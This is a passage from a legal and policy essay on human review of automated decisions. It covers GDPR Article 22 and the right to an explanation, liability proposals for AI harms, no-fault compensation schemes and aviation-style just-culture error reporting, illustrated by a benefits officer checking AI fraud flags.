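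The SCHUFA reasoning may not apply inside a single agency. The Court stressed that three parties were involved, whereas a benefits claimant can demand answers from the one agency that both runs the system and employs the officer. A court might therefore skip that reasoning and ask directly whether the officer's review was meaningful. In the closest Dutch case, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that produced reports on possible welfare fraud, in 2020. It found that a report significantly affected the private life of the person concerned, but, as Biber recounts, it based its ruling on the right to privacy and did not decide whether the reports fell under Article 22.

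### The right to an explanation

People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The CJEU explained what this means in a February 2025 ruling. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a plan costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

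According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it applied, but need not disclose the algorithm. If it claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court can examine them in private, according to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court also suggested that it may be enough to tell someone how much different personal data would have changed the result.

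Such an explanation could help the benefits claimant more than the officer's review. If the agency told her which bank account the system had used, she would know at once that it was a stranger's, which the officer has no way of knowing.

However, she may have this right only if the human review was a sham. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Uber and Ola judgments, criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting Article 15(1)(h) to solely automated decisions. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam reading, a claimant whose officer worked hard on the file but could not see the faulty data may have a weaker right to an explanation than one whose officer clicked "confirm" without looking. Article 86 of the AI Act should reduce this problem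 for high-risk systems, because it also covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output.

### Newer rules in the Netherlands, Britain and the EU

In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention, in which it says that time pressure and unclear screens can undermine a reviewer. The law firm CMS reports that the authority also plans practical guidance on the right to an explanation.

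The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 and puts the guidelines' idea into statute. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

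The Act also allows most significant automated decisions, as long as the organisation informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which benefit claims often contain. Critics can fairly object that people lose a general protection against automated decisions. But organisations also have less reason to use a token reviewer, because the law will usually let them automate a decision openly.

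Human review on request can be a much better use of an officer's time. The officer who gets 300 flags a day can properly check only 15, and about 15 of the 300 are wrong. If all the wrongly flagged claimants complain, and nobody else does, she can spend the day on their cases, and they can tell her things that her screen doesn't show.

In practice, many affected people won't complain. Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed fraud findings that claimants had not appealed and later reversed about 70 per cent of them. People also go without money until somebody hears their complaint. Some courts would object to full automation by public bodies in any case. According to Biber, an administrative court in Lazio ruled in 2019 on software that had assigned Italian teachers to schools, and held that automation may play only an auxiliary role in such decisions.

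The European Commission proposed its own amendment to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package on data rules separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties. The draft drops the language of a "right" and lists when organisations may use solely automated decisions, with the grounds still being contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The main change is that an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Under the 2017 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" if the organisation could achieve the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means.

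That would give a bank less reason to hire someone to approve automated loan refusals. It would make little difference to a benefits agency, which would normally need a law authorising its automated decisions. The draft also keeps the word "solely", so the agency would still have a reason to claim that a human decided.

### Judging the arrangement and not the reviewer

Uber lost in the Amsterdam appeal court because it could not show that its staff in Kraków made a difference to the decisions. The court did not need to find that any of them was lazy or dishonest. This is close to the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the organisation answers for giving an employee an empty role and cannot protect itself by putting her name on a decision. As in *Deutsche Wohnen*, nobody has to identify a guilty employee first.

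The burden of proof also helps the person affected. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles, as the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA judgment. A claimant who has never seen the officer's screen or logs could hardly prove that the review was empty, so it is more reasonable to expect the agency to prove that the review was genuine.

An employer can still discipline the reviewer afterwards, for example by arguing that its protocols were sound and that she ignored them.

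The focus on the arrangement disadvantages some claimants. Suppose the officer normally reads her files but skips the bank's letter in one case. The guidelines address people who *routinely* apply automated results, so a court would probably find that the agency had a real human process that failed once. The claimant would have to rely on national liability law, as she would if no computer had been involved.

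Effort is the hardest thing to prove. Like the AI Act, the guidelines cover causal power and epistemic access but have no equivalent of the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require. An agency can document an officer's training, her powers and the time she has for each case, but not whether she was paying attention. If agencies respond to Article 22 by demanding more paperwork, they may get fuller records of the same routine approval. Testing officers with planted errors would provide better evidence, and an agency whose officers did well would have good reason to show the results to a court.

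Oversight under the AI Act is meant to reduce risk, but even a real decision by a human may not do so. Suppose a system flags 100 people for fraud and 5 of the flags are wrong. A conscientious officer spends half an hour on each case, corrects 3 of the 5 errors, and mistakenly clears 6 people who did commit fraud. The agency ends up with 8 wrong decisions instead of 5. Article 22 does not apply, because she plainly took part in every decision, but if the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, her review increased the total harm.

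The opposite can happen too. An engineer who monitors complaints might notice the faulty bank matching and switch it off, preventing hundreds of wrong suspensions. Her oversight is effective, but she has not decided any individual case. If nobody else reviews the remaining flags, the suspensions are still solely automated, and the agency still needs an exception and the safeguards that go with it.

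## Proposals to place liability on the enterprise or a fund

Uber was held responsible under data protection law for a review process that had no substance. Supporters of enterprise liability would go further and make the organisation that runs and profits from an activity pay for the harm that activity causes, even if nobody can prove that its staff did anything wrong.

The benefits agency chose the fraud system, decides how many officers to employ and saves money by employing few. It can also insure against mistakes far more easily than an officer. An officer who reviews 300 flags a day lets through about 14 errors. If each error costs the claimant €900, the losses come to roughly €12,800 a day. Nineteen more officers at €250 a day would cost €4,750 and could catch all the errors. Only the agency can decide to hire them, and it would save money by doing so if it had to pay for every loss.

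If only one claimant in ten seeks compensation, however, the daily bill falls to about €1,280 and the agency saves money by leaving the errors alone. Liability without fault could therefore improve the agency's incentives by making claims easier to win.

### Why negligence fits AI errors badly

A claim for negligence succeeds only if the defendant could have prevented the harm by taking reasonable care. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that this condition often fails when people act on an AI system's advice. Many such systems look for patterns that people cannot see. A doctor who receives a treatment recommendation tailored to one patient may have no sound basis for rejecting it, and may learn that it was wrong only when the patient is hurt. If using the system was reasonable, the doctor was not negligent in missing an error that no doctor could have detected. A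 court must then either leave the patient without compensation or hold the doctor strictly liable while calling it negligence.

Limits on attention create a similar problem. Courts could require the driver of a partly automated car to stay as alert as if she were steering, which most people can't do for long. Or they could require only what an average person can manage, and more victims would go uncompensated. Negligence law has always held people liable for some momentary lapses that nobody can avoid entirely. Selbst worries that AI will make such liability, now the exception, the usual case, which would put overseers in Elish's moral crumple zone.

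He also points out that an AI tool can reduce errors overall and still harm people who cannot show that anyone was at fault. Suppose a hospital misdiagnoses 10 per cent of cancer screenings and an AI tool cuts this to 5 per cent. Among 1,000 patients, errors fall from 100 to 50, but many of those 50 may be people whom the doctors would have diagnosed correctly without the tool. Because the hospital acted reasonably in using the tool, these patients have nobody to sue for negligence.

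Suing the manufacturer may not help people harmed by an AI tool's errors. A tool that errs in 8 per cent of cases may be defective if an acceptable one would err in 5 per cent. But five of every eight victims would probably have suffered an error anyway, and no one can tell which five. A court that requires each victim to show that the defect more likely than not caused the harm could reject all eight claims.

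*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) would keep negligence but treat an algorithm as negligent if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose human drivers injure someone 900 times in 900 million miles, and automated cars 50 times in 100 million. The combined rate is 0.95 injuries per million miles, so a car with a rate of 0.9 passes, although its rate is nearly twice the automated average of 0.5. The standard gives companies a clear target and gets stricter as AI improves, but people injured by that car would still receive nothing in negligence.

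Selbst's argument doesn't excuse every overseer. He discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because such patients had received urgent care in the past. A doctor who could see this and still followed the model might well be negligent. So might the benefits officer who had half an hour and left the bank's letter unopened. Selbst favours compensation that does not depend on fault, but he is uneasy about telling users of complex machines that they bear no liability for carelessness.

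### Strict liability for companies and agencies

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) asked the European Commission to propose strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems. Parliament adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The Commission instead proposed the fault-based AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, revives strict liability in a simpler form. *Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck, 2014), an older American proposal, concerns inexplicable accidents involving fully autonomous machines.

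| | European Parliament | Bertolini | Vladeck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim | Any operator, for the whole loss | One operator, or the provider and deployer | The companies that make the machine and its parts, jointly |
| Which harm | Harm from listed high-risk systems | Harm from high-risk systems | Accidents for which it is unreasonable to blame anyone |
| Cap | €2 million for death or injury, €1 million for property and some economic loss | None | None proposed |
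| Insurance | Compulsory | Taken out by the operator, which passes the cost on in its prices | Cost built into the machine's price |
| Recourse | Other operators, by their degree of control, and the producer of a defective system | Anyone in the supply chain who contributed | The companies share the loss without proof of which one erred |

Parliament defined an operator as someone who has a degree of control over a system's risks and who benefits from its operation. This would normally mean the benefits agency, and perhaps a software company that keeps supplying data and support. The officer would be liable to the claimant only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A self-employed recruiter who runs her own system would be an operator and would need insurance.

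The caps apply to the combined claims of everyone hurt by the same operation of a system, so if three people suffer injuries worth €4 million in total, each receives half of their own loss. This makes the risk easier to insure but leaves the victims of a large accident bearing part of the loss. Bertolini objects that one figure cannot suit both a household gadget and a driverless car.

The benefits office might escape strict liability. Parliament intended strict liability for systems that act autonomously and endanger people more or less at random, such as pedestrians in a public square. Operators of other systems would be liable only for fault. The law would presume fault, but an operator could rebut the presumption by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into use properly, monitored it and installed the updates. The benefits office could cite the overworked officer as proof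 that it had monitored the system.

Bertolini mainly criticizes Parliament's plan for allowing too many possible defendants. He imagines a driver with an AI-controlled artificial arm who swerves off the road and dies. The driver may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread a nerve signal, or a technician may have serviced it badly. Making several operators jointly liable does not help the driver's family much if they must first show whose risk caused the crash. Joint liability also leads every operator to insure against the same accident. Bertolini would give the victim one obvious defendant, who could avoid paying only in cases of *force majeure* (an extraordinary outside event) and perhaps when the victim had been totally reckless.

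Under his plan, the claimant would seek her €900 from the agency without having to find out whether the software matched the wrong account or the officer skipped a letter. The agency could then combine the claims against the software company. A single claimant is unlikely to sue over €900, but an agency that had paid 1,000 claimants for the same fault would have €900,000 to recover.

Bertolini expects operators to spread the cost through their prices, but a benefits agency doesn't charge for its services, so taxpayers would pay. Strict liability also removes only the need to prove fault, so a job applicant would still have to show that the AI system was the reason he didn't get the job, and he may never know who else applied.

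Vladeck's reasons for strict liability are fairness to blameless victims, the companies' ability to spread losses, lower legal costs and greater predictability for innovators. He borrows from the American doctrine of common enterprise, under which related companies can be liable for one another's conduct. His version covers the companies that design, program and build a driverless car. He thinks it would be unfair to make the owner pay, since the owner had nothing to do with the accident, though he accepts that compulsory insurance for owners might be simpler.

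A common enterprise that included deployers such as the benefits agency would therefore go beyond his proposal. There is a good case for including them, because the agency's caseload and the company's software cause harm together. But his rule would need another change to protect overseers. It applies only when no person can reasonably be blamed, so a company would have a strong incentive to argue that the officer should have caught the error.

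### Newer proposals and their limits

Legal scholars disagree about how far strict liability should extend. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue asks what kind of risk remains after everyone has taken care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He supports enterprise liability for some physical harm but not for the market losses of people who follow an AI adviser, because a market crash hits all of them at once and no insurer can spread that risk. Welfare benefit decisions are a borderline case because an insurer could cover scattered mistakes by officers, but a faulty averaging rule like Robodebt's can produce hundreds of thousands of claims at once.

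*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to how a person and an AI agent worked together. It distinguishes three cases: the person uses the agent purely as a tool, the person plans with the agent, or the agent drifts into conduct of its own. Ordinary rules on defects and warnings would still govern tool use. This approach seems fairer than treating everyone who clicked "approve" alike, but courts would have to reconstruct each interaction, the kind of expensive inquiry Bertolini wants to avoid.

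Others would improve negligence law and apply it to developers. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer should not escape liability just because the exact route to the harm was novel or obscure. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when an AI model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That might help someone defrauded by an AI agent, but probably not the benefits claimant, since a mistaken bank match isn't much like fraud.

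### Compensation without a defendant

Sweden and New Zealand compensate many injured patients without establishing who was to blame. Under Sweden's Patient Injury Act, healthcare providers must carry insurance that pays for injuries an experienced specialist could have avoided. The insurance also covers injuries from faulty medical equipment or from staff handling it wrongly, so the insurer need not decide whether the equipment or the staff caused the injury. Each patient can receive up to roughly 12 million kronor, and patients remain free to sue instead. The insurer can pursue a manufacturer under product liability law, but it can recover from staff only for intent or gross negligence.

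New Zealand went further, and since 1974 a public body, now called the Accident Compensation Corporation, has covered accidental injuries of almost every kind. It pays for treatment, 80 per cent of lost earnings up to a limit, and a capped lump sum for permanent impairment. In return, people with a covered injury cannot sue for ordinary damages, though courts can still award punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Levies on employers, earners and vehicles fund the scheme, along with taxes. A separate commissioner investigates complaints about healthcare, so a patient can seek an explanation without suing.

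The scheme covers harm from equipment failures and from delays in treatment. The man the triage tool put at the back of the queue would probably qualify without proving anything about the software or the nurse. But the law excludes injuries that are *solely* due to a decision about how to allocate resources. If the tool had worked and he had waited only because the hospital employed too few nurses, he might get nothing from the scheme, even though management would be most responsible in that case.

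Neither scheme would pay the benefits claimant, because she has no physical injury. A government could set up a fund for wrong decisions, but it would have to choose between paying a standard amount quickly and assessing each loss carefully. The mistaken payments reported after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show the risk of paying quickly.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects one kind of overseer from prosecution: the "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take control of an authorised vehicle while it drives itself. She commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for the vehicle's driving. The regulator can fine the entity, order it to correct a fault, or suspend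 or withdraw its authorisation.

If the vehicle asks the user to take over, it must give her enough time and cope safely if she doesn't respond. Once that time runs out, the immunity ends and she is responsible for the driving again. The immunity also doesn't cover duties unrelated to how the vehicle drives, such as being sober enough to take over, having insurance and not leaving the car parked illegally.

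Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was liable, including the manufacturer. Compensation is capped at £1.2 million for property damage but has no cap for injuries. The insurer may be able to recover from the owner if the owner made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install a critical safety update.

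Together these laws give supporters of enterprise liability most of what they want, but only for vehicles that are safe without constant human monitoring. Neither McGee nor Vasquez would have had immunity, because Autopilot required him to watch the road and she was monitoring a test car. The benefits officer is in a similar position, because her employer relies on her to catch errors. A law that copied the British approach for office work would protect people the system doesn't need and leave out most of those whom Article 14 of the AI Act concerns. The British Act's main provisions are also largely untested. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring them fully into force in the second half of 2027.

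### Whether protected overseers would stop taking care

Enterprise liability could give officers less reason to check the AI's work, since they would never have to pay for mistakes. But it would remove less pressure than it seems to, because employees in Germany and France already pay little or nothing for ordinary mistakes. The experiments on accountability also suggest that it matters a great deal what people must answer for.

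An agency that pays for its overseers' errors still has ways to influence them, and a reason to use them. It can review files, plant errors to test its officers, retrain them and discipline those who don't read the files. American military hospitals offer some evidence that an employer's liability affects how staff work. Soldiers on active duty cannot sue over negligent treatment there, but relatives treated there can, and the government pays rather than the doctor. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found suggestive evidence in 2019 that patients who couldn't sue received about 5 per cent less hospital care, measured by spending, with no measurable harm to their health. Doctors therefore seem to respond to the risk of claims that they don't personally pay.

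Insurance can preserve an employer's incentive to prevent harm if premiums depend on its record. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work in the United States would be over 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation, a no-fault scheme that charges many employers more when their workers are hurt. However, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that American no-fault laws for drivers, which limit their liability to one another, had raised traffic deaths by about 10 per cent. An earlier RAND study had found no such effect. Drivers have no manager to check their work, so they are only loosely comparable to an officer.

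The evidence about companies is also weaker than the staffing example suggests. Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability has increased investment in safety, and credits safety regulation and reputation more. He therefore defends strict liability as a way to compensate victims, not to prevent accidents. If he is right, an agency might keep paying claimants without hiring the 19 officers. No study seems to have compared how many errors AI overseers catch when they are personally liable and when only their employer is.

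For these reasons it makes sense to keep personal liability for intentional harm and perhaps for gross negligence, as Parliament's text and the Swedish scheme do. An officer who knowingly confirms false flags should not be able to leave taxpayers to pay the damages.

### How the cost can return to the overseer

Even if the law makes a software company liable, the company can use its supply contract to pass the cost to the agency that buys its software. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contractual limits on liability distance AI makers from the harm their products cause, and proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. Parliament's draft would have voided agreements that reduce a victim's rights. It did not ban terms limiting liability in contracts between companies and public bodies, but asked the Commission to consider whether a ban was needed.

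The agency can also dismiss the officer. Enterprise liability might make this more likely, because each error would appear in the agency's accounts with her name beside it. Suppose 20 equally careful officers each let through an average of five compensated errors a year. Two or three of them will probably have eight or more by chance, and a manager looking for savings could easily conclude that they were careless. None of the three strict liability proposals restricts dismissal, so the officer's protection would have to come from employment law or a collective agreement.

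A fund creates a different problem because it can separate the cost of an error from the organisation that caused it. If 100 agencies contribute equally, one that causes an extra €100,000 of harm pays only €1,000 of it. New Zealand hospitals pay no levy that rises with the number of patients they injure. A tax on vaccine sales finances the American vaccine injury fund, which Vladeck describes as a form of enterprise liability.

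Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in insurance. It encouraged member states to set up temporary funds only in exceptional cases, such as a mass accident whose losses far exceeded the caps.

A fund could charge higher levies to agencies with worse records and recover its costs from a software company whose product was defective. But Parliament also noted that insurers lack historical data on AI claims. A levy based on claims would also reward an agency for making it hard to complain. The fund would do better to set levies by re-examining a random sample of each agency's decisions, including those nobody had challenged.

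## Just culture: reporting errors without punishment

An agency that has to pay for its errors has a reason to correct them, but it must first find out about them. The benefits officer may be the only person who knows that her screen leaves out the bank data, or that she nearly confirmed a wrong flag this morning. If she expects punishment, she will probably not report this, and the agency will make the same mistakes with other claimants.

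Suppose an overseer realises that she confirmed a wrong flag last week. If she stays silent, there is a one in ten chance that her manager will discover the error and discipline her. She counts discipline as a loss of 10, so her expected loss from silence is 1. If her manager also disciplines people for errors they report themselves, she loses 10 by reporting, so she stays silent. If reporting earns her immunity, she loses only 0.25, for the paperwork, so she does better to report. Immunity gives her this incentive only because silence still carries a risk, and if the agency never disciplined anyone, she would have to report out of goodwill.

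A just culture is a policy of not punishing people for honest mistakes they report, while still punishing gross negligence and wilful violations. Aviation has practised it the longest.

### The European aviation rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines a just culture as one that does not punish people for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and some ground staff must report any event that may pose a significant risk to safety, and must do so within 72 hours of learning about it. Their employer then has another 72 hours to pass the details to the authorities. A voluntary system collects reports of lesser events and other hazards.

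Each organisation must appoint people to handle the reports independently, keep names confidential and look for the hazard behind the event. If they find a safety risk, the organisation has 30 days from the report to send the authorities its preliminary analysis, and normally three months to send the final one. It must also tell staff what it changed, since people are more willing to report if they can see a result.

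The regulation gives three main protections to people who report an event and to anyone their report mentions:

- Their employer may not penalise them on the basis of the report.
- Nobody may use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.
- The state may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that it knows about only from the report, unless its criminal law provides otherwise.

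These protections do not cover wilful misconduct. They also exclude a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", combined with a profound failure of professional care, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. An ordinary careless slip falls well short of that threshold.

### The American reporting system

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

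The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), pilots and controllers did not trust an agency that could punish them. NASA, which cannot discipline pilots, therefore took over the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

The FAA does not use these reports for enforcement, but it may learn of a violation in some other way. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that it can then still record the violation, but will not fine the person or suspend their licence if:

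- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years;
- they can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached, so its reporting system mainly protects people who report near misses and minor violations.

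Until 1979, a single report gave immunity to everyone involved in an event. The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, wanted to abolish the immunity. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324, and that one airline had given its pilots blank forms to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had actually failed because the FAA had not checked with NASA in time. They compromised by limiting the immunity to the person who files the report. The FAA still acknowledges that some people report mainly to reduce their culpability, but says this is increasingly rare.

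### Whether protection increases reporting and prevents accidents

The evidence that protection increases reporting is fairly good. The FAA ran an earlier scheme for reporting near collisions from 1968 to 1971. Eisenbraun writes that when the FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell so sharply that it eventually abandoned the scheme. Reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over collecting them in 1976. Both claims come from congressional testimony, much of it by aviation groups that wanted to keep the immunity. The FAA had also apparently offered to waive punishment in 1975, so the tenfold rise may reflect trust in NASA more than immunity.

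Denmark made aviation incident reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive in August 2001. Over the next two years, reports of problems during flights rose by more than 75 per cent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and the authorities acted on them. But because Denmark introduced all three changes at once, the figures don't show how much of the rise came from immunity and how much from compulsion.

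The results from health care are weaker. *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety* (Edwards, 2018) surveyed 270 American hospitals. The vast majority said they had adopted just culture but reported responding to errors no less punitively than before. Adopting a just culture policy may therefore change little about what staff expect.

For *From blame to learning* (2026), Badran, Khalifa and colleagues trained 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital in just culture and gave questionnaires to 400 staff nurses before and after. After the training, the nurses said they kept silent about problems much less and reported errors more often. The study had no control group, and nurses who knew about the training may have given the answers their managers wanted. Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. For example, the test result for the head nurses' perceptions is lower than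 the published averages and standard deviations allow.

*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 health-care studies and found that staff generally suffered less distress after an incident when their organisation was supportive and non-punitive. None of the studies followed staff over time to see whether they reported more incidents or spoke up more. The review focused on how incidents affect staff, so it may have missed research on reporting alone.

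More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Suppose staff in an office make 1,000 errors a year and report 5 per cent of them, which gives 50 reports. If errors fall to 800 and staff report 10 per cent, the office receives 80 reports. It would also receive 80 if errors rose to 1,600 and staff still reported 5 per cent. A fall in reports is also ambiguous. According to AIN (2025), when reports to an American business-aviation programme fell, the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) cautioned that the reason might be lower participation rather than better safety. ACSF (2026) later concluded that its data show where risk is concentrated, but not how much it has changed.

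NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents they prevent. The best evidence that reports improve safety comes from individual cases. Eisenbraun describes one in which controllers near Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet at night, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of its kind, and NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. The change probably made flying there safer, but nobody can show that it prevented a crash.

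### An officer with 90 seconds

Suppose the benefits office adopts a just culture. The officer who gets 300 flags a day confirms one after 90 seconds. A week later the claimant phones about her rent, and the officer finds a letter in the file that disproves the flag. The officer then reports which documents she had opened, what her screen showed, how many cases were waiting and what would have revealed the error.

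Someone outside the officer's line of management should examine the report, because the manager who set her caseload has an interest in blaming her. Small agencies could share a reviewer, as small aviation organisations may. The reviewer would compare her account with the system's logs and look for similar errors in other cases. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, which applies just culture to health care, recommends redesigning the system after human error, coaching people who take unwise risks and reserving discipline for reckless behaviour. The table applies that approach to the officer.

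| What the reviewer finds | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Neither her screen nor the file showed that the bank match was wrong | Correct the software and the screen |
| The letter was in the file, but she had 90 seconds per case | Reduce the caseload |
| She had half an hour, but skipped the file because her colleagues usually do | Coach the whole team |
| She had half an hour, and kept confirming flags in ten seconds after repeated warnings | Consider discipline for gross negligence |
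| She recorded a phone call that she never made | Discipline her for wilful misconduct |

The agency would restore the claimant's payment and search for other people affected by the same fault. It would send the software company an anonymous description of the false bank match and the information missing from the screen. It would also tell its officers what had changed.

Reporting would probably work less well here than in aviation, because the officer seldom hears about the errors she lets through, whereas a pilot usually finds out that he descended too low. The agency would have to tell her the results of appeals and audits. It would also need to protect her from discipline based on its logs. The EU aviation rules restrict what an employer may do with information from a report, but the agency's software already records that she confirmed a flag in ten seconds, and a manager could discipline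 her on that evidence without using her report.

### Serious incidents and whistleblowers

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. The European Commission says the aims of reporting are to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. It published draft guidance for providers and deployers in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Article 73 will probably have little effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

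These duties fall on organisations, although the overseer may be the first to notice a problem. Article 73 does not protect her if she admits her part in it. The article also covers only incidents with serious consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. A pattern of discriminatory suspensions could qualify, but one claimant's €900 loss might not, and an error the officer caught in time would not.

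Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects individuals who report breaches of the Act. An agency that dismisses an officer who had reasonable grounds for reporting a breach must prove that it had another justified reason. But an honest mistake or an unhelpful screen may not break any law, so the directive may not protect an officer who reports one. If she reports her own misconduct, the report would not excuse it.

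| | Just culture | Article 73 | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who makes or sees an error | The provider | Someone who learns of a breach through work |
| What they report | Errors, near misses and hazards | Serious incidents | Breaches of the law |
| Protection for the reporter's own honest error | Yes | None | Not in itself |

### Who decides, and who answers

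Somebody still has to distinguish an honest error from gross negligence. In European aviation, each organisation writes its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and a national body hears complaints. A benefits agency that adopted the policy voluntarily would have no such body, so officers would have to trust their employer to make the distinction fairly.

Protection also depends on which test applies. Rotor & Wing International describes how hard it can be to tell whether a violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate", as the American system requires. For a long time, the leading case was *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), in which a US appeals court held that an inadvertent act is not the result of a purposeful choice. An officer with too little time to check every flag chooses to confirm most of them unread, so she might get no immunity under that test. The European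 test seems fairer to her because it depends on whether she seriously disregarded an obvious risk and failed in her professional responsibility.

An employer's policy does not bind prosecutors. The EU regulation leaves national criminal law in place, but requires aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance how to balance justice against the need for safety information. In its review of the regulation, the European Commission found that organisations were submitting more and better reports but had difficulty applying the just culture provisions.

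EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, holds a conference every two years where members of the judiciary and aviation professionals discuss such conflicts. The September 2025 conference was about automation and AI. EUROCONTROL's *Human Factors Newsletter* (2025) reports that the law is struggling to keep up with the technology, and that legal frameworks often leave prosecutors and courts little room to adapt. The definition of just culture may also need revising. If nobody has taught a controller when an AI assistant is likely to be wrong, it is hard to say whether following its advice was "commensurate" with her training.

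The pilots' organisations ECA (European) and IFALPA (worldwide) argue that humans should keep full control of all flight operations and remain accountable for them. This is reasonable as long as accountability comes with control. A pilot who remained accountable after an AI system had taken over much of the control would be in a moral crumple zone.

Victims may object that nobody has to answer for what happened to them. Under the EU regulation they can still bring civil claims, and enterprise liability would make it easier for the benefits claimant to recover her €900. She may also want an explanation, which the agency can give without naming the officer. The regulation protects everyone a report mentions, so if the agency copied that rule, the manager who set the caseload might also escape discipline. The agency could instead protect only the staff who handle cases, but managers would then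 have a reason to discourage reports.

AI incidents also lack aviation's independent investigators. Every EU country has a safety investigation authority for air accidents and serious incidents. Under Article 73, the provider investigates its own system and reports to a market surveillance authority that may also be able to fine it. The FAA was in a similar position in 1975, when pilots did not trust it with their reports. A neutral body like NASA might get more candid reports from overseers and software companies, but it would need experts in fields as different as welfare, medicine and recruitment. AI could help it sort the reports. Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Forum 2026 Report* (2026) notes that aviation organisations already use AI in safety reporting and analysis.
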